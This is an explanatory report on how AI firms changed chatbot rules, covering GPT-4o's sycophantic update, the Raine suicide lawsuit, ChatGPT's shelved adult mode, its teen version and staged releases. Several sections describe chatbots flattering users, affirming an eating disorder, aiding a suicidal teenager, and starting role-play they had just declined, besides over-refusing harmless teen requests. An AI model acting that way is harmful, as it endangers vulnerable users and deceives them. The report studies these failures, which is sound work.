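The starting figure of 4.66 almost matches the overall rating in Marlvel.ai's *Google Gemini App Audit* (2026). A simple average of 33.7 million ratings could fall from there to 3.86 in under two weeks only if more than nine million people gave the app one star. The 3.86 figure is much more likely to be the average of recent reviews alone. People often write reviews because an update has annoyed them, so recent reviewers could easily give lower ratings than all raters combined, even if the filters had stayed the same.

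MWM's own report on an earlier update supports this reading. In June, MWM's *Google Gemini v1.2026.2171801 Fuels User Backlash with Increased AI Hallucinations* put the iPhone app at 2.87 stars, yet AppFollow's *Google Gemini* later showed an all-time average of 4.7 in the US App Store, so MWM's figures are evidently not the scores shoppers see there. The June drop of 0.79 stars also nearly matched August's 0.80, and reviewers blamed invented facts, lost image-editing tools and a layout fault in Arabic. An update can therefore cause a drop this large without any complaints about filters.

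Gemini's users also had other complaints in August. They told Israel Hayom that the chatbot froze, lost context from a few prompts earlier and switched from Hebrew to Arabic mid-answer. Some suspected Google of saving money by having the model reason less. On 4 September, within days of the update, Google shut down its older Assistant on mobile devices and directed people to Gemini, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Assistant Shutting Down On Mobile Devices On September 4*. Some people who had been content with Assistant may have criticized Gemini because they were irritated by the change.

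The discontent lasted into the autumn. *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (Walker, 2026) reported on 3 November that more than 60% of over 1,200 voters in a readers' poll thought Gemini had got worse in recent months. Readers chose whether to vote, and the complaints that prompted the poll were about misunderstandings and poor performance. By then Google had also taken newer models away from free users and the Pro models away from subscribers to its cheapest plan (Walker, 2026, *Survey shows Google's recent Gemini downgrade isn't going down well*).

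### What tightening may have cost Google

Stricter filters probably lost Google some goodwill. The angriest complaints came from people who used Gemini heavily, often for fiction, and some were paying for it. One writer on the developer forum planned to pay for Grok instead, although she thought it was the weaker product. Workalizer described developers considering a move to ChatGPT. If many users switched, a company would have a commercial reason to keep its filters loose.

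Threats to leave and bad reviews don't always lead to cancellations or lost sales. In its June report, MWM estimated more than 15.7 million US iPhone downloads over 30 days, even though the reviews it tracked already averaged only 3.66 before that month's update. Cancellations, or time spent in the app by people who had run into a filter, would better measure how much the filters hurt Gemini, but only Google could produce those numbers.

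## GPT-4o's flattering update and ChatGPT's rules on self-harm

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update did well on OpenAI's measure of how often people return to ChatGPT, but it made the chatbot so sycophantic (eager to flatter and agree) that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

OpenAI had changed the model's behaviour in a way that its own Model Spec discouraged, but it had not relaxed a content rule. GPT-4o is also central to lawsuits over suicide and self-harm. In one, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI relaxed its rules on the subject in May 2024 and again in February 2025. When the company replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model in August 2025, users protested and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back.

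### How the update got through testing

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and in line with the Model Spec. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment, published on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that this signal and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

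The results of OpenAI's automated tests before release generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in a live comparison, and they seemed to like it. For their *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four employees told them that people using this version, known internally as HH, were also more likely to come back every day.

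OpenAI admits in its post that some expert testers who tried the model by hand thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but maintains that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI missed a vague hint or overrode a specific warning.

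OpenAI released the update despite its own staff's doubts, because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". It later described this decision as "the wrong call". In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI had blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback.

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached all users the next day. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. The first correction came about three days after the rollout began, whereas xAI took much longer to restrict Grok's pictures.

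Some of the flattery was dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, credited to Bloomberg, in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and received them. OpenAI's guidelines had classed encouraging eating disorders as self-harm content since 2022. OpenAI had not changed this rule, but by making the model more agreeable, it had made violations more likely.

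The reversal was also incomplete, because OpenAI went back to a late-March version, called GG internally, that was sycophantic too. Sam Altman acknowledged on X that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. The problem predated HH, since company leaders had received a series of strange emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had.

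OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's personality block a launch, even when user ratings were good. It also promised to announce small updates. It had not announced the GPT-4o update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle.

### The rules the Raine family says OpenAI removed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August. They allege that the chatbot gave him information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help write a note. Fortune (2025) reported that he mentioned suicide 213 times in the conversations and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.

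In October 2025, the family added a claim that OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards twice. *News Alert* (2025), a press summary of the new filing, described this as a change of legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct aimed at increasing engagement. Much of the claim rests on three OpenAI documents. Two are versions of the Model Spec, and the family's *First Amended Complaint* reproduces the relevant part of the third, which is the oldest.

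| OpenAI's document | Requests for self-harm material | Users in distress | The family's allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines of July 2022 | Refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | Nothing specific in the passage the family cites | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide |
| Model Spec of May 2024 | "must not encourage or enable self-harm" | "should not change or quit the conversation" | OpenAI abandoned refusal to keep users talking |
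| Model Spec of February 2025 | "must not encourage or enable self-harm" | "should never change or quit the conversation" | OpenAI stopped treating self-harm as prohibited content |

The family's description of the 2022 guidelines is broader than the wording. Long before the lawsuit, Fortune (2023) reported that the guidelines told ChatGPT to decline requests for inappropriate content. That covers a request for a poem glorifying suicide, but a teenager who writes that he wants to die may not be requesting any such content. The word "depicts" is broad, however, and OpenAI's trainers may have applied the rule to every mention of suicide. Their instructions and examples would show whether they did.

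OpenAI published its *Model Spec* on 8 May 2024, five days before GPT-4o. The document kept a ban on helping with self-harm and added guidance on supporting people in distress. If a user asked for painless ways to die, the model was supposed to refuse and point them towards help. If a user admitted to feeling suicidal, it was supposed to respond with sympathy and give crisis numbers. The document also included a line about not quitting the conversation, which seems at least partly meant to stop ChatGPT from brushing people off, since OpenAI listed changing the subject as a bad answer.

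The press summary goes further than the complaint and claims that staying engaged became OpenAI's "primary directive", with the ban on encouraging self-harm secondary. OpenAI had ranked the ban higher, making it a rule that neither users nor developers could override. They could override the line about staying in the conversation, which was a default.

It is also unclear whether this document shaped GPT-4o. OpenAI wrote in the document, "We have not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", although parts of it came from guidance the company had already used in training. The instruction to keep talking could therefore be older than May 2024, or OpenAI could have started training on it later. Publication five days before the launch looks suspicious, but it does not show when ChatGPT's behaviour changed.

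The February 2025 revision openly loosened the rules in some respects. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) promoted it as a commitment to intellectual freedom "without arbitrary restrictions", with guardrails against real harm. OpenAI moved self-harm from the section on prohibited content to one on taking extra care in risky situations, which the family treats as a second removal.

But OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) repeats the ban word for word under its own heading, "Do not encourage self-harm", and gives it the highest level of authority. It still requires the model to refuse when someone asks for painless ways to die. The press summary's claim that OpenAI "downgraded the prohibition on encouragement" is therefore wrong, and even the complaint states that the ban remained. Moving the rule did not in itself weaken it, because the rule against helping with illegal activity was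 in the same section and also required refusal.

The bigger change was in how OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to treat people in distress. The line about ending conversations changed from "should not" to "should never", and the model was now supposed to help users "explore what they are experiencing". The complaint's better argument is that if a model's safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer, an instruction never to end the conversation gives them more time to fail. But someone who has just confided in a chatbot might take a flat "I can't answer that" as one more rejection. OpenAI had reason to replace the old refusal, though a supportive reply followed by a firm handover to a person would also have been an improvement.

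The family also points to Adam's use of ChatGPT, which rose from under an hour a day in December 2024 to nearly four hours by March 2025, and attributes the increase to the February revision. The figures don't show how much of the increase came from the revision rather than from his worsening condition or other changes to the model over the winter. The complaint also quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing the 25 April update, released two weeks after Adam died. He could have used the March version, which Altman's remark also seems to cover, but that remark is separate from the admission quoted in the complaint.

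### Safeguards that weakened in long conversations

ChatGPT often failed to follow its written rules, and the family's evidence for this is stronger than its evidence about the Model Spec. According to the complaint, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o, suggests that the company had tested GPT-4o with one harmful question at a time. GPT-4o scored 100% on the test for self-harm instructions, but its score fell to 73.5% when OpenAI tested it in conversations with several turns.

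On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about its safeguards. The complaint quotes OpenAI's admission in the post that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long exchanges. For example, ChatGPT might correctly recommend a suicide hotline at first but break the rules many messages later. In the same post, OpenAI described its safety classifiers as a second layer of protection.

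According to Adam's family, neither layer protected him. OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but the company never stopped a conversation. The family says the system gave a self-harm score of 0% to the last photograph he uploaded, which showed preparations for suicide. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

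This looks more like a failure to enforce a rule than a decision to relax one, unless OpenAI knew at GPT-4o's launch how badly the safeguards worked. The family alleges that Altman brought the launch forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and squeezed months of safety testing into a week. Much of this comes from press reports, including an employee's remark that "We basically failed at the process." But the team whose testing reportedly suffered was responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. More time might not have revealed how the model responds to a suicidal teenager after hundreds of messages, especially if the company was testing its responses about self-harm one question at a time.

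OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI said in its 25 November 2025 court filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also cited his statements to ChatGPT that he had experienced recurring suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

Those facts are relevant to what caused his death, but they don't show that ChatGPT followed OpenAI's rules. The Model Spec required the model to refer people to help and to refuse to enable self-harm. ChatGPT met the first requirement by referring him to help a hundred times, but it clearly broke the second if the conversations quoted in the complaint are accurate. A court would still have to decide whether that failure caused his death and whether OpenAI is legally responsible for it.

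### The lawsuits in late 2026

*Raine v. OpenAI*, an online encyclopedia entry, lists the Raine case as ongoing. Other families have since sued, and by 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, treats an AI developer's legal responsibility for such deaths as an open question.

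On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. The states filed eight separate suits with shared lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), though news reports sometimes present them as a single case. Florida had sued in June, so nine state courts may have to consider many of the same claims. All the claims are still allegations.

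Unlike the Raines, the states mainly argue that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They don't have to prove that the company loosened a rule if they can show that its promises were false. They also cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement. In a second set of claims, they accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI has responded that it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

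### Return rates and the daily-user target

Some evidence from inside OpenAI supports the claim that it put engagement first. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot, though some colleagues had questioned why that mattered. By April 2025, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure of success, and HH did well on it.

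OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the reporters that the company watches whether people come back because that shows ChatGPT is useful. But people also return to a chatbot that flatters them, which makes this measure less reliable for ChatGPT than for most products. In OpenAI's own research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users and asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more, but in either case OpenAI could not safely assume that more use meant more benefit.

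In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange". Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack said he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the newer, safer ChatGPT was not connecting with users. An attached memo included the most specific usage target reported, a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

The memo shows that managers saw the safer model as a commercial problem, but not that they proposed weakening its safeguards. A company can also increase daily users by making a product faster or more useful. In a post on its approach to the Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that it intends to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". A target for daily users does not contradict that, since it measures people rather than minutes. But HH had shown that a version could bring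 more people back each day by flattering them, so a team under pressure to meet such a target would need a separate test to rule out flattery as the cause of any increase.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases explain why OpenAI's safety staff wanted a less agreeable model, but the figures cannot show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, or whether some people would have had one without it. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At ChatGPT's size, that was about 560,000 people.

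### GPT-4o's return and retirement

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu. The new model validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab involved, said it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI said it had since improved its safeguards for long conversations.

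Many users wanted GPT-4o back. Some told OpenAI that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. Others had built their work around the old model or objected to losing it without warning. Within about a day, Altman promised to restore it for paying subscribers, and it was back in their menu less than a week after the launch.

OpenAI had now reversed two decisions in four months after users complained. In April they said ChatGPT flattered them too much, and in August many asked for the more flattering model back. These were probably not all the same people, since someone who asks a chatbot for help with code may find praise irritating, while someone who talks to it every evening may miss the warmth. OpenAI could see both groups' complaints on social media, but it could not use them to measure the risk to users who were too unwell to notice a problem.

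OpenAI did not relax its written rules on self-harm when it brought GPT-4o back, but it restored access to a model it considered worse than GPT-5 on sycophancy and emotional reliance. Fortune reports, in its account of the Raine lawsuit, that on 26 August OpenAI described GPT-5 as a significant improvement over GPT-4o in both areas. By then, subscribers had been able to choose GPT-4o again for about two weeks. Many were adults asking for something they valued, which is a fair argument for giving them the choice, but the people most likely to choose the old model included those most attached to it.

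In mid-October, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. Users could choose from several personalities, and he promised erotica for adults. The announcement came the same month as Turley's Code Orange, so commercial pressure may have influenced the decision. But users had been asking for a warmer chatbot since August, and OpenAI had been planning to offer a choice of personalities since its first post about the April update.

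OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o in stages. It removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, and said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given the size of ChatGPT's audience, that could still have been hundreds of thousands of people. Some of them protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead with the removal. Ground News' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* carried a notice that on 16 February developers would also lose access to the version used in ChatGPT.

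## ChatGPT's adult mode and its rules for teenagers

In October 2025, Sam Altman promised a friendlier ChatGPT and, by December, erotica for verified adults. OpenAI delayed this "adult mode" twice and shelved it in March 2026, before the public could use it. Most of the changes OpenAI reversed in these years drew complaints after they reached users, but people objected to adult mode before its planned release.

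Meanwhile, OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's rules for teenagers, most visibly with ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. To treat adults and teenagers differently, the company tried to tell them apart, mostly by how they used the chatbot.

### The promise and the delays

Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was confident it could keep minors out of sexually explicit conversations, The Next Web reported. He presented the change as part of the company's principle to "treat adult users like adults".

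There is a good case for the principle. Adults can legally buy erotic novels in most countries, and unlike Grok's edited photographs, a written scene between invented characters doesn't humiliate a real person. Joanne Jang had made a similar argument for OpenAI's looser image rules.

Altman announced a launch date before OpenAI had solved the practical problems. The company delayed the launch from December to the first quarter of 2026. On 25 March, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had postponed adult mode indefinitely.

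### Why OpenAI dropped it

OpenAI presented the retreat, like Sora's closure that week, as a way to move resources to robotics and software agents. It also told the *Financial Times* that it planned "long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments" before deciding what to release.

According to The Next Web's summary of the newspaper's reporting, the project was in much more trouble. OpenAI had built its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers struggled to make them write it reliably. When the engineers used training data that included sexual material, the models also wrote scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. Changing the usage policy was therefore not enough to launch adult mode.

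OpenAI's advisers feared that explicit chats would make some users unhealthily attached to ChatGPT. One warned of a "sexy suicide coach", when the company already faced lawsuits over users' deaths. Some employees could not see how the work served OpenAI's mission of building AI that benefits humanity. According to two people familiar with the matter, some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside".

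OpenAI's explanation and the reporting are compatible. The research it promised is about emotional attachment, which worried its advisers, and a company looking for projects to cut would naturally start with one that its investors disliked. But "other priorities" leaves out the most important point, which is that OpenAI could not have released adult mode safely in March even if it had been the company's top priority, if the reporting is right. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. That is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how its managers weighed the objections.

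The investors' view also suggests that loosening a rule is not always an easy way to win users. By March, some investors evidently thought adult mode would not bring in enough to justify the damage. OpenAI was courting business customers, who might not want to buy from a company known for explicit chats.

OpenAI has not ruled out adult mode, but there was little sign of a revival by autumn 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an update released on 6 August, describes a filter intended to stop graphic erotic content from reaching ChatGPT users. A month later, the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica published *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), whose headline announced that OpenAI was considering adult content. The article itself described the old plan, which still had no launch date, and noted that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests.

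### Guessing who is an adult

In January 2026, OpenAI said it would automatically give minors an under-18 version of ChatGPT. It uses a machine learning model to predict each user's age. *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, lists the signals: the account's age, when the person is active, how they use ChatGPT, what they talk about and their stated age. Someone who asks about algebra every weekday at four o'clock is probably a pupil, but could be a teacher or a parent helping with homework.

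OpenAI applies its extra protections to users it believes "may be under 18", so in principle it should treat doubtful cases as teenagers. An adult wrongly placed in the teenage version can switch by proving their age to an outside identity verification company. OpenAI has no comparable way to correct the mistake when it gives a teenager adult access, because the teenager has little reason to report it.

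If the model misclassifies a teenager as an adult, the teenager loses the extra protections and, under adult mode, could also have obtained erotica. Adults misclassified as teenagers get refusals meant for children and have to provide proof of identity to end them. OpenAI can make one of these mistakes rarer by changing the confidence required to treat someone as an adult, but this makes the other more common.

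Suppose 1,000 teenagers and 9,000 adults use ChatGPT. The error rates below are invented to illustrate what might happen if OpenAI configured the same model in three ways.

| Setting | Teenagers treated as adults | Adults treated as teenagers | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 100 (10%) | 900 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Cautious | 20 (2%) | 2,250 (25%) | 2,270 (22.7%) |
| Permissive | 300 (30%) | 180 (2%) | 480 (4.8%) |

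On the even setting, the teenage version would have 1,800 users, half of them adults. The cautious setting protects nearly all the teenagers but restricts a quarter of the adults. The permissive setting makes the fewest errors overall because adults far outnumber teenagers. A company that judged its model by total errors would therefore choose this setting, even though it protects teenagers least and gives adult access to three times as many of them as the even setting does.

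This makes it hard to interpret the most widely repeated figure about adult mode. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's internal tests had found an error rate of about 10%, but not whether the model was mistaking adults for teenagers or teenagers for adults. If most of the errors were adults mistaken for teenagers, the main effect would have been annoyance. But if 10% of teenagers were getting through, many would have had access to erotica. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, so if one in ten were a teenager, as in the example, that would have been ten million teenagers.

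OpenAI could have avoided much of this by requiring proof of age from everyone who wanted erotica. Altman seemed to promise that with the phrase "verified adults", but the reported plan relied on predicting users' ages instead. Firm identity checks would have kept out more teenagers, but adults would have had to connect an identity document to their sexual conversations.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT's age prediction in September 2026. Its testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and then behaved like much younger users. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts, during and after school hours, on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school coursework. They also told ChatGPT they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged this in its replies, but OpenAI never moved any of the accounts to the teenage version.

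A few accounts are too few to estimate an error rate, and a week may be too short for a system that looks at long-term habits. But a user who says she is 13 should at least count as a doubtful case. The test also showed that the chat model had picked up the user's age, but the system that chooses the protections had not acted on it.

Dropping adult mode made this kind of failure less serious, because a 13-year-old with an adult account now gets ordinary ChatGPT, which isn't meant to write erotica for anyone.

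### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is a set of prompts, safety classifiers and other features, not a separate app or model. OpenAI turns it on for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* that the company planned to try to enrol all young users automatically.

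Elgan (2026) reports in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that OpenAI tightened its restrictions on self-harm, eating disorders, violence, dangerous activities and sexual content. Constantin (2026) writes in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the chatbot was also supposed to avoid romantic language and any suggestion that it had feelings. The section of OpenAI's Model Spec on users under 18 tells the model not to take part in first-person sexual or violent role-play, even when it isn't graphic. Read literally, this rule would stop a 16-year-old from playing a knight in a sword fight. OpenAI accepted that the model would refuse more harmless requests from teenagers than from adults.

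Some of the new features are harder to reconcile with these rules. The Youth AI Safety Institute pointed out in August that teenagers can choose a "friendly" style for ChatGPT and increase its warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI said such settings could make the chatbot feel personal without leading users to confuse a tool with a human relationship. That may be true for most teenagers, but excessive warmth was a large part of the problem with GPT-4o.

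### What outside testers found

On 7 October, the institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until the company could offer a safe version. Its testers had sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half between 13 July and 17 August and half between 25 August and 28 September. They used the same prompts and the same kinds of accounts in both periods, which let them compare ChatGPT's answers before and after the launch.

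The most detailed results concern mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists read 390 prompts and decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. The testers sent these from accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| Share of the 201 answers that... | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
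| referred the user to a specific type of professional | 68% | 58% |
| gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is a difference of about six answers and could easily be chance, but the ten-point drops are harder to dismiss. The share of answers naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression but rose from 4% to 58% for drug and alcohol use. ChatGPT also asked questions, such as whether the user had taken anything or felt faint, in almost all of the answers before the launch but in only 13% afterwards.

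The teenage version may not have caused these changes. On 6 August, during the first round of tests, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's main model with new ones from the GPT-5.6 family. The institute accepts that the change of model could explain some of its results, and OpenAI's own tests make this more likely. In simulated long conversations about self-harm, the new GPT-5.6 Sol followed OpenAI's rules in 90.1% of its replies, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. OpenAI said the drop was statistically significant, but that it had not seen more bad answers in live experiments. The cause matters for deciding whether OpenAI's new rules made ChatGPT worse or failed to make up for a weaker model.

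The institute's harsh rating reflects how often ChatGPT failed to direct users to help. The institute expected it to do so in 95% of the cases that called for it, and ChatGPT fell short on three of the five most severe kinds of harm. However, ChatGPT generally didn't help testers to harm themselves, and reviewers judged many of its answers clinically sound. In one conversation, it refused to give a 13-year-old a minimum number of calories and repeatedly told her to speak to her mother and a paediatrician.

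OpenAI's new alerts for parents also did badly. The testers linked more than a dozen new accounts to parent accounts and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that alerts only start working about three hours after the accounts are linked. The institute then found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than that and others hadn't, which weakens the test, but the delay doesn't explain every missing alert. The delay also means that a parent who links the accounts during a crisis may get no warning for the first three hours or so.

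OpenAI had written a stricter rule for ChatGPT but did not fully enforce it. ChatGPT refused open requests for romantic or sexual role-play both before and after the launch. But when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as though it were her partner. It also told a tester that it would not role-play someone threatening to hurt herself with a gun, then began the scene in the next sentence. The testers had got round the limits on violent role-play in the same way before the launch.

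Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media made a broader version of this point in an interview for *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). He said parents would expect a chatbot that warned them about trouble, didn't act like a friend and didn't simply do their child's homework, but the new version behaved much like the old one in all three respects. The testers found it slightly worse on homework. With the tutoring mode off, ChatGPT usually suggested turning it on but still completed the assignment in all 80 attempts, compared with about 80% of attempts before the launch.

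The results also weaken Elgan's argument that the teenage version is an admission that OpenAI knows how to make ChatGPT less harmful and could do so for everyone. He has a point about claims to have feelings, which few adults need from a chatbot. But OpenAI can't simply switch such behaviour off. The new version still told testers that its favourite colour was probably deep blue, and reassured a user whose friends were worried about how much she talked to it: "You don't have to stop talking to me."

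### Firearms questions that appear harmless

OpenAI went further in the autumn by adding stricter limits on what teenagers could ask about firearms. *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* (Chen, 1 November 2026) reports that the limits apply even when a question "appears harmless". A pupil writing about the First World War or preparing for a hunting safety course could have a good reason to ask such a question.

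When teenagers ask about guns, OpenAI decided that it could not rely on a question's apparent innocence, which is almost the reverse of Jang's case against blanket refusals. The choice is defensible because someone planning violence can ask a series of questions that each look innocent. But the limits will also apply to some adults, because the age prediction will mistake them for teenagers.

### The lower score for GPT-6 Luna

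On 7 October, the same day as the institute's assessment, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card for two updated models. GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI was about to release to free users, reportedly scored 0.904 on a test of sexual content for under-18s. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, had scored 0.984 in August.

OpenAI had introduced this test with the August models. It gives a model difficult prompts based on real conversations, including attempts to get round the rules, and scores how well the answers follow OpenAI's standards for teenagers, with 1 as a perfect score. If the two results are comparable, the share of answers that broke the rules rose from 1.6% to 9.6%. OpenAI chose the prompts because they were hard and warned that the scores do not show how often failures occur in normal use, so they don't measure how often teenagers' conversations with GPT-6 Luna contain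 sexual material.

The two scores may not be fully comparable, because OpenAI cautioned in August that its policies, test questions and grading change over time. The August card called this part "Disallowed Content for Users Under-18", while the October card called it "Safe Completions for Users Under 18". OpenAI may have changed only the heading, or it may have changed what it counts as a good answer.

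Even if the whole drop is real, the smaller model would score roughly what ChatGPT did a few months earlier. The first version of GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.888 on the same test, and an update in May raised its score to 0.958. The decline also doesn't seem to have affected every model in the new generation. OpenAI said in September that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship, applied age limits more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol.

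A new model can score lower and produce more sexual content for teenagers without anyone at OpenAI loosening a rule, because training that improves one behaviour can weaken another. Deliberately loosening a rule could even raise the score, as with OpenAI's image tests, because the company marks the answers against its own standards.

After measuring the drop, OpenAI still had to choose whether to delay the launch, retrain the model or rely on its other safeguards. It faced a similar choice in August, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.914 on the equivalent test for all users, down from 0.970 for the model it replaced. OpenAI released it anyway and pointed to its separate filter for graphic erotic content. OpenAI tests its models without such filters, so if the filter also covers GPT-6 Luna, fewer bad answers will reach teenagers than the score implies. The Youth AI Safety Institute reported more reassuring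 results on sexual role-play, but they can't show how well filtering works with GPT-6 Luna because its testers finished on 28 September, nine days before OpenAI published the model's system card.

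## Staged release promises from GPT-2 to the safety frameworks

When a new model does worse than its predecessor on a safety test, as GPT-6 Luna did, the company usually decides for itself whether to delay the launch. It may promise a staged release for products it considers risky, widening access only after seeing what the first users do.

According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey from Stanford University, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages so that it could check the model for bias and prepare for misuse before the larger versions came out. The company also wanted to let the public get used to such models. Irene Solaiman, who worked on that release, noted in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that stages have no standard length, and that research on a model's social effects can take weeks, months or years.

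A staged release can also be just a slow launch. A company keeps its promise if it states the conditions for each step beforehand, publishes evidence that they have been met, and does not take the step just because a rival has launched. Going ahead without meeting the conditions, or rewriting them once they become inconvenient, breaks the promise. If the company never stated any conditions, outsiders can show that it promised very little, but not that it broke its promise.

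A rival's launch is the hardest factor to judge because it can be a good reason to release a model. If anyone can download an equally capable model, withholding another may protect nobody.

### GPT-2, 2019

GPT-2 could continue a short prompt with several fluent paragraphs, which was new in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abusive posts, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the staged release. It therefore released only a small version at first, with 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It then released versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November.

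OpenAI did not announce in February what would have to happen before the next release. By May it was listing factors it had considered, such as how easily people could produce coherent text with each model size, signs of misuse, and how soon others were likely to build a copy. But no finding on any of these would have required it to stop releasing larger models.

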